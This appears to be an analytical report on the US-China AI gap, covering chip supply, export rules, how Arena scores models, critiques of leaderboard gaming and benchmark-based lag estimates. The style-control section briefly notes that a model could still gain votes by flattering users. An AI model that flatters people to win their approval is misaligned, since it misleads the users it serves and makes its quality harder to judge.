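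Huawei also can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply of it as Huawei in 2026. That ratio could fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia would then be getting about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times.

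The Horinger data center had a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and a hardware cost of $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Horinger's figure includes more than hardware, so the difference in hardware cost is smaller than these numbers suggest. Land and construction are cheaper in China, and Moody's finds that Chinese companies build data centers at a lower cost per megawatt, but a megawatt supports less computing when the chips are less efficient.

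Buying smuggled chips involves middlemen and legal risk, and Nvidia won't service them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling, though trade data can't show what was in the shipments.

Renting abroad avoids most of these problems. Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company could legally use advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The largest project in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use such chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since nearly all the traffic during training is between chips in the same data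 center, and the developer in China only needs to send instructions and receive results. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

In November 2026 the US restricted this arrangement with a new rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips in any data center worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm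 Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. TPP, or total processing performance, is the government's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than in the clusters that train leading models. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, which should help ByteDance keep TikTok running but not help it train its models.

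If the US refused every license and nobody evaded the rule, Chinese developers would lose the roughly one million H100-equivalents in the rental row, more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. The actual effect depends on how many licenses the department grants, and nobody will be able to measure it for some time. The rule did not affect the models that Stanford HAI compared in March 2026, because their developers could still rent abroad.

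### Which ratio answers which question

The ratios of computing power are the most relevant for those models, and they range from about 5 to 14. The location estimate of about 7 is probably the best single figure. It is based on customs records and includes Chinese-made chips, but it leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. All of these ratios compare countries, not developers, so the gap between Anthropic and ByteDance could be quite different.

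| Measure | US figure divided by China's | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private investment, 2025 (Quid) | 23 | How much more did outside investors put into American AI companies? |
| AI computing power owned by five US companies and by all Chinese companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 14 | How much more do the biggest American buyers own, leaving out smuggled and rented chips? |
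| Number of data centers, 2025 (Cloudscene) | 12 | How many more facilities of any kind does one directory list? |
| Capex of large technology companies, 2025 (UBS, with the correction above) | 7 to 10 | How much more did these companies spend on long-lived assets in the year before the March 2026 ranking? |
| AI computing power added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 7 | How much more AI hardware went to the US? |
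| Capex of large technology companies, 2026 (Moody's and Rhodium) | 5 to 7 | How much more are they spending on capacity for later models? |
| AI computing power in the US and available to Chinese companies anywhere (ChinaTalk and Epoch AI) | about 5 | How large is the gap once smuggled and rented chips count for China? |
| Data center power capacity, end of 2025 (International Energy Agency) | 1.9 | How much more electricity can data centers of all kinds draw? |

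## Reading the 2.7% performance gap

The 2.7% gap is a 39-point lead divided by a score of 1,464, so it would change if Arena had started its scale at another number. The point difference is more useful because it converts into an estimate of how often voters would prefer one model's answer to the other's. For the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, that estimate was about 56% to 44%.

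### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena reads the two anonymous answers and can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favor any model that mostly faced weak opponents. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the site's first announcement, addressed this with Elo ratings from chess, which change after every game and change more when the result is a surprise. Arena later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that uses all the votes at once.

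Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the newer method in a paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*. The method gives each model a single number for its strength and assumes that the difference between two models' numbers determines the odds that one beats the other. A program then searches for the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. Some pairs of models meet much more often than others, so the program gives more weight to votes on rare pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the program can estimate how A would do against C even if the two have never met.

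Finally, Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, so that the scores look like chess ratings. Arena calls this step "purely cosmetic". On the resulting scale, the model with the higher score has

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. A lead of zero gives 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, or a win rate of 91%.

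For Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, d is 39. Dividing by 400 gives 0.0975, and 10 to the power of −0.0975 is 0.80, so Claude's expected win rate is 1/1.80, or 56%. If 100 voters compared Anthropic's model with ByteDance's and each chose a winner, about 56 would choose Anthropic's.

### The gap from 2023 to 2026

The same formula converts the earlier gaps into win rates.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Lead in points | Lead in percent | Expected American win rate |
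| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | GPT-4, over 1,300 | ChatGLM-6B, under 1,000 | over 300 | over 30% | at least 85% |
| February 2025, in the 2025 edition | a Google model, 1,385 | a DeepSeek model, 1,362 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| February 2025, in the 2026 edition | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

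The first row probably makes China look further behind than it was. ChatGLM-6B was a small open model from Tsinghua University and the only Chinese model among the nine on Arena's first leaderboard. The 300-point gap therefore compares OpenAI's best model with a Chinese model that happened to be on the site and may not have been China's best. By January 2024 the gap was 9.26%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). If the Chinese model had between 1,100 and 1,200 points, the gap was a little over 100 points, or a win rate of about 65% for the higher-rated model.

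The two rows for February 2025 differ on the size of the lead and on which American company had it, probably because the 2026 edition uses scores that Arena has adjusted for writing style, while the 2025 edition mentions no such adjustment. The 2026 edition's figures for February 2025 are the right ones to compare with March 2026, because Stanford HAI took both from the same adjusted leaderboard.

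Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models "have traded places at the top" several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the best American systems. No pair of scores in the chapter's text shows a Chinese model ahead, but with a gap of five points, the order could easily have changed from week to week.

Even the 39-point gap depends on the version of Claude used. In the chapter's separate ranking of the top 15 models, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons at length before answering scores about 1,510 points. That would put it 46 points, or 3.1%, ahead of ByteDance's 1,464, with a win rate of 57%.

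### Why the percentage has no fixed meaning

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. Without the 1,000 points that Arena adds for appearance, Claude would have 503 points and ByteDance's model 464. The lead would still be 39 points and the win rate still 56%, but the lead in percent would be 39/464, or 8.4%. If Arena added 2,000 points, the percentage would be 1.6%. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10 degrees, because zero is just the freezing point of water.

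The percentage also falls when scores rise, even if the lead in points stays the same. A 39-point lead would have been 4% of ChatGLM-6B's 985 points on the first leaderboard. This effect is small next to the real narrowing since 2023, but it's a reason to compare points or win rates over time rather than percentages.

The 2.7% gap doesn't mean that the best Chinese model was 97.3% as good as the best American one, and dividing the 23-fold difference in investment by that gap would be meaningless.

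### Where the "17.5 to 31.6 percentage points" came from

The Next Web reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures appear in the 2025 edition of the Index and come from four tests with fixed questions, not from Arena. That edition gives the American lead on those tests at the end of 2023 and a year later.

| Test | What it contains | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
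| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | General knowledge in many subjects | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions, many with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

The Next Web's range also leaves out the smallest gap, 13.5 points, and gives the wrong date. The date it gives, May 2023, is when the Arena chart in the 2026 edition begins, so the writer may have combined the two sources.

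These tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a percentage point is one more correct answer per hundred questions. Arena points measure something else, so subtracting 2.7% from 17.5 percentage points is meaningless. In consistent units, the gap on all four tests in the table shrank within a year. On Arena, the expected American win rate fell from at least 85% to 56%.

### Margins of error

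Arena estimates each model's score from a limited number of votes, so it publishes a range around the score that should contain the true value 95% of the time. It also gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank depends only on how many models have a whole score range above its own, and Arena treats two models as tied if their rank ranges overlap. In March 2026 the top 15 models were within about 46 points of each other, and many of their score ranges overlapped.

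The 39-point lead in the table corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. By a rough calculation, telling that from a coin toss with 95% confidence takes about 300 votes between the two models. The five-point lead of February 2025 would take about 18,500. Arena needs fewer direct votes than this because it also uses each model's results against other opponents. Leading models usually collect thousands of votes, so the 39-point lead is probably real, but the five-point lead may well have been noise.

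Anthropic's first place is less certain than its 39-point lead over ByteDance. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a way to find the few most influential votes, remove them and recompute the scores. It reports that removing a handful can change the top of the ranking. xAI's best model was only eight points behind Anthropic's, so this matters much more for the claim that Anthropic was first than for its lead over ByteDance.

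One number per model may also not be enough to give accurate odds. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Arena's formula gives inaccurate odds for closely related models, such as two versions from the same developer. However, most votes compare unrelated models, and correcting for the problem hardly changes the ranking. Claude and Dola-Seed come from different companies, so this problem probably doesn't make the 56% badly wrong.

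### Style and substance

Voters may prefer a long, neatly formatted answer to a better one that looks plain. In 2024 LMSYS, the research organization that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control, which *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. For each vote, style control measures how much the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It then estimates how much each difference affects votes, together with the models' strengths. A model no longer gets credit for votes attributed to length or formatting.

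Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists. Style control lowered OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Shifts this large could easily account for the disagreement about February 2025.

The 2.7% includes this correction, so the criticism that ByteDance's model simply wrote longer answers is weak. But the correction could remove credit that a model deserved, since an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning. The original version of the correction also ignores tone, so a model could still gain votes by flattering the user.

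### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns how developers use it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say that their experience of submitting a model led to the study.

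"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many unreleased versions on Arena and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Even equally good versions would get different scores by chance, so publishing only the highest score would raise the developer's rank.

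To see how much this could matter, the team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a 38-point difference that is almost the same as the gap between the US and China in March 2026.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers had a data advantage, because developers can collect the requests users send to their models on Arena and use them in training. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks changed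 little. That suggests developers can improve their models' Arena results without making the models much better in general.

Another complaint was that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to be dropped. If Arena drops models while users' requests keep changing, old and new scores may be based on different kinds of questions, which can make the Bradley–Terry model's rankings unreliable.

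LMArena rejected most of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer can test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which disappear as new votes come in. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so a large gain there doesn't mean a large gain on Arena. It promised that after heavy private testing, it would mark scores as provisional until another 2,000 votes arrive.

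The company is right about the identical copies, because each score had a margin of about 20 points in either direction and a difference of 17 points is ordinary noise. It is also right that the study's simulation is weak evidence of the real size of the effect, because the researchers chose how much the simulated versions varied. The study also reports the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

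The reply is weaker when the versions actually differ. LMArena considers it good if testing helps developers find their best model, and new votes won't remove the resulting gain because voters do prefer that version. But the version voters like most may not be the best for other work. Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

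It's hard to know whether these problems widened or narrowed the 2.7% gap. The developers that Singh and colleagues found to benefit most were American, so Arena may have exaggerated the American lead in early 2025. But their data end almost a year before March 2026, and ByteDance could also have tuned its model for Arena's voters. The 39-point difference is small enough that a developer's choice of version could have created it or hidden a larger one.

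### Whether everyday questions can separate the best models

Even a perfectly run vote can't reveal a difference that the questions don't test. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker open model from Meta, on 30 requests from each of several topics, and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. Both models recommended films well enough that the judge had little reason to prefer either.

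The overall win rate therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose one request in five is hard, the stronger model wins 80% of the votes on those, and the rest are easy enough that the two models split the votes evenly. The stronger model then wins 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% of the votes overall. These proportions are invented, but they show that a 39-point lead could come from a small advantage on every question or a large advantage on the hardest fifth.

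Voters also miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 battles again, checking facts with a search engine for three to five minutes each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. In comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2, the voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. Under Arena's formula, those rates correspond to a gap of about 250 points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the students. The sample is small and the models are old, so these numbers can't be used to correct the 2026 gap, but they suggest that quick votes can make a gap look smaller than careful checking would.

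Most of the conversations are also short, with an average of 1.3 turns and 95 tokens per request in the data up to January 2024. About 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Such votes barely test abilities that would matter to businesses that use a model to work through a large set of documents or write software for hours.

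The score is also relative, so it doesn't show whether either answer was good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People had become harder to satisfy, and even individual voters became so over time. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This suggests that rising standards don't distort comparisons of Arena's gaps between years very much.

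The March 2026 scores show that people liked the best Chinese model's answers almost as often as the best American model's. The scores came from blind comparisons on mostly everyday requests and were corrected for length and formatting. Someone using a chatbot for short, ordinary questions would probably have noticed little difference. But 14 of the top 15 models were American, and they came from four companies, each with a model ahead of ByteDance's, the only Chinese model close to the top.

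## Measuring the gap with other tests, up to December 2026

Tests with checkable answers can separate models that Arena's voters can barely tell apart. In the first half of 2026, evaluators using such tests estimated that the best Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending mostly on which tests they chose. In early December, one independent index showed a gap of about three months.

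This *lag* is the time between an American model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model reaching the same level. Unlike Arena's 2.7%, a lag doesn't change if someone moves the scale's zero point. But a four-month lag can mean a bigger performance gap in one year than in another, depending on how fast the leading models are improving.

### The count of notable models

The AI Index's count of notable models for 2025, 50 American and 30 Chinese, comes from Epoch AI's hand-picked list as of February 2026. OpenAI supplied 19 of the 50, and without those the US would have had 31, one more than China.

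The count also doesn't measure quality, because each model on the list counts as one, however capable it is. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and a much smaller version, GPT-5 nano, on the same day. The two are about ten points apart on Epoch AI's own scale of capabilities, which is more than the gap between the best American and Chinese models at the end of that year.

A count of models gives some idea of how active a country's developers are, but it also depends on how many versions of each model they release. If OpenAI had released fewer versions of GPT-5, the American total could have been smaller even though its best model was just as good. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models.

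### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of tests into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Combining many tests helps because the hard ones still separate models that all get nearly full marks on the easy ones.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

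The scores from late 2025 fit that average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking each scored about 145. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap equals nearly eight months of progress. The error ranges for Gemini (151.5 to 159.4) and Kimi (142.8 to 147.0) do not overlap.

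In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This comparison isn't strictly between countries, but the strongest open-weight models of the period came largely from China.

The average gap over those months was eight points, though, hardly smaller than the nine points of late 2025. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be a lag of seven months, not four. A four-month lag is consistent with that gap only if the leading models were improving faster than before, by perhaps 24 points a year. This estimate is rough, since scores jump when a new model comes out. But it suggests that much of the fall from seven months to four came from faster progress by the leading models, and not from Chinese models coming much closer in capability.

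The gap did narrow later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at five ECI points on 1 September.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro took that position in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

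CAISI uses a statistical program that gives each model a number for its ability and each task a number for its difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the actual results. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two numbers. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, much as a 400-point lead on Arena means ten times the odds of winning a vote.

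OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed almost always, but the difference is less than 3 percentage points.

Claude Opus 4.6, which led Arena in March, scored 999. Its 199-point lead over DeepSeek's model, which came out about two months later, gives it about three times the odds of solving a task. On Arena, its 39-point lead over ByteDance's model gave it only 1.25 times the odds of winning a vote. The two comparisons involve different Chinese models and different kinds of odds, but one would expect this contrast if most Arena questions are too easy to separate the models.

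In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The table gives some scores from the two evaluations, in percent.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics for high schools | 100 | 97 | 99 |
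| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rules of abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | no score |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Complete hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |

The mathematics test no longer separates the models. It has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one problem. On two other mathematics competitions, the Chinese models were within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified both test software engineering, but GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek's model by seven points on one and by 34 on the other.

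One possible reason is that SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. Solutions to public problems can end up in a model's training data, and developers can choose training methods that raise scores on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and shows an even wider gap than PortBench. Long tasks, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows, probably separate models better whether or not they are secret.

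CAISI's estimate also depends heavily on its choice of tests. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Of the nine tests it ran on DeepSeek's model, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond the only one for hacking. Together with PortBench, these would make up half the total weight, and they are the three tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst compared with GPT-5.5. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics would reasonably estimate a shorter lag.

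The Commerce Department also runs the export controls on chips, so CAISI isn't disinterested. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. Its estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, though longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months for 2026.

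### What developers report about their own models

Chinese developers have usually reported smaller gaps with the frontier than CAISI has found. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, then eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

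This doesn't mean the developers made up their scores. A company can publish only correct results and still look better than it would on tests chosen by someone else. American companies choose which results to publish too.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, had mixed results even on Moonshot's own list of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 published tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, on only 12. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six months, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

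CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. It couldn't complete the hardest stages, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the earlier GLM-5.2 evaluation, that model scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

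So Moonshot had closed about half the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 within a month of GLM-5.2's release, but Mythos Preview still scored almost twice as high as Moonshot's model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking tasks and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

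### Why other indexes give shorter lags

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines several tests in its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 came third on that index in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mozilla, the top four models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open-weight.

The Intelligence Index gives much shorter lags than CAISI for the same models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on the index. DeepSeek V4 Pro came 2.2 months after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2 came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. CAISI's evaluations imply lags of eight and six months, respectively.

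The evaluators use the same Chinese models and release dates, so nearly all of their disagreement must come from which tests they choose and how they run and combine them. No mix of tests is neutral, because an index full of questions that every good model can answer will make the lag look short, while one full of tasks that only the newest American models can do will make it look long.

Tests also lose their usefulness quickly. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a test of agents that use a computer's command line, but 28.3 on version 3.0. A better model has little room to pull ahead on the older version. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides its history of open models since 2022 into eras and looks at the tests that mattered in each.

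### Where things stood in late 2026

The most recent estimate is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. This index keeps one scale over time, whereas the tests behind the Intelligence Index change between versions. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

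When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by one day every day, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score. Measuring the lag on release day, as yaroslavvb did, therefore gives the shortest figure for Chinese developers. An average over the whole period between releases would be longer, which may explain part of the difference between the published estimates.

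The lag, measured on each model's release day, has been shrinking. Raschka found a lag of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, so American companies' lead depends entirely on models whose weights they keep private.

Raschka's comparison leaves out closed Chinese models, and one of them may be better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba claims the model rivals those from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the lag in December was shorter than three months. But DeepSeek and Z.ai made similar claims earlier in the year, and CAISI's tests did not support them.

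| Measure | Chinese model | American model at a similar level | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | varies | 7 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
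| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking skills (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | varies | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| The same, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |

### How "3%" and "nine months" can both be right

Two articles from the autumn seem to contradict each other. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. On 27 November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

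China Daily is a state newspaper, but its 3% figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial data company. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at about 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and it attributed the latest fall to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. ChinaTechNews, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), gives the 6% figure for June. It also mentions Chinese models' places in LiveBench, a ranking of models on questions with checkable answers, which suggests that the percentages are probably differences in LiveBench scores.

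A 3% gap in score can correspond to a lag of many months. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, it scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index, 3.5% below the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3. But OpenAI's o3 had already passed Kimi's score in April, almost seven months earlier.

In China Daily's own article, Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to about two or three months. That is close to Raschka's 64 to 93 days.

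Nine months is the top of a range in Ahmed's article, and the headline is that Chinese models "may fall behind" by that much. Ahmed names tighter export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as the threats. The figure is better read as a warning about how large the lag could become than as a measurement that contradicts Raschka's, although CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that some tests had put the lag at nearly nine months in the spring.

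### What a lag means for the work a model can do

A lag in months is easier to interpret when converted into the length of task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer tasks.

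If Chinese models follow the same curve some months later, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months / 3.6)

For a lag of three months, the exponent is 3/3.6, or 0.83, and 2 to the power of 0.83 is about 1.8. So when the American model can complete 27-hour tasks, the Chinese one can complete tasks of about 15 hours.

| Lag | How many times shorter the tasks are | Chinese time horizon when the American one is 27 hours |
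| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |

At the lowest estimate, a lag of three months, a Chinese model could take on most of the work an American one could. At the highest, nine months, it could handle only jobs of about half a working day, while the American model could handle more than three days' work. Someone who asks only for short pieces of code might not notice a difference in either case.

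The calculation assumes that both countries' models improve at the same rate, but they may not. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found that time horizons doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, open models would eventually catch up. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and the ratio of task lengths at 1.74, which matches a doubling time of 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

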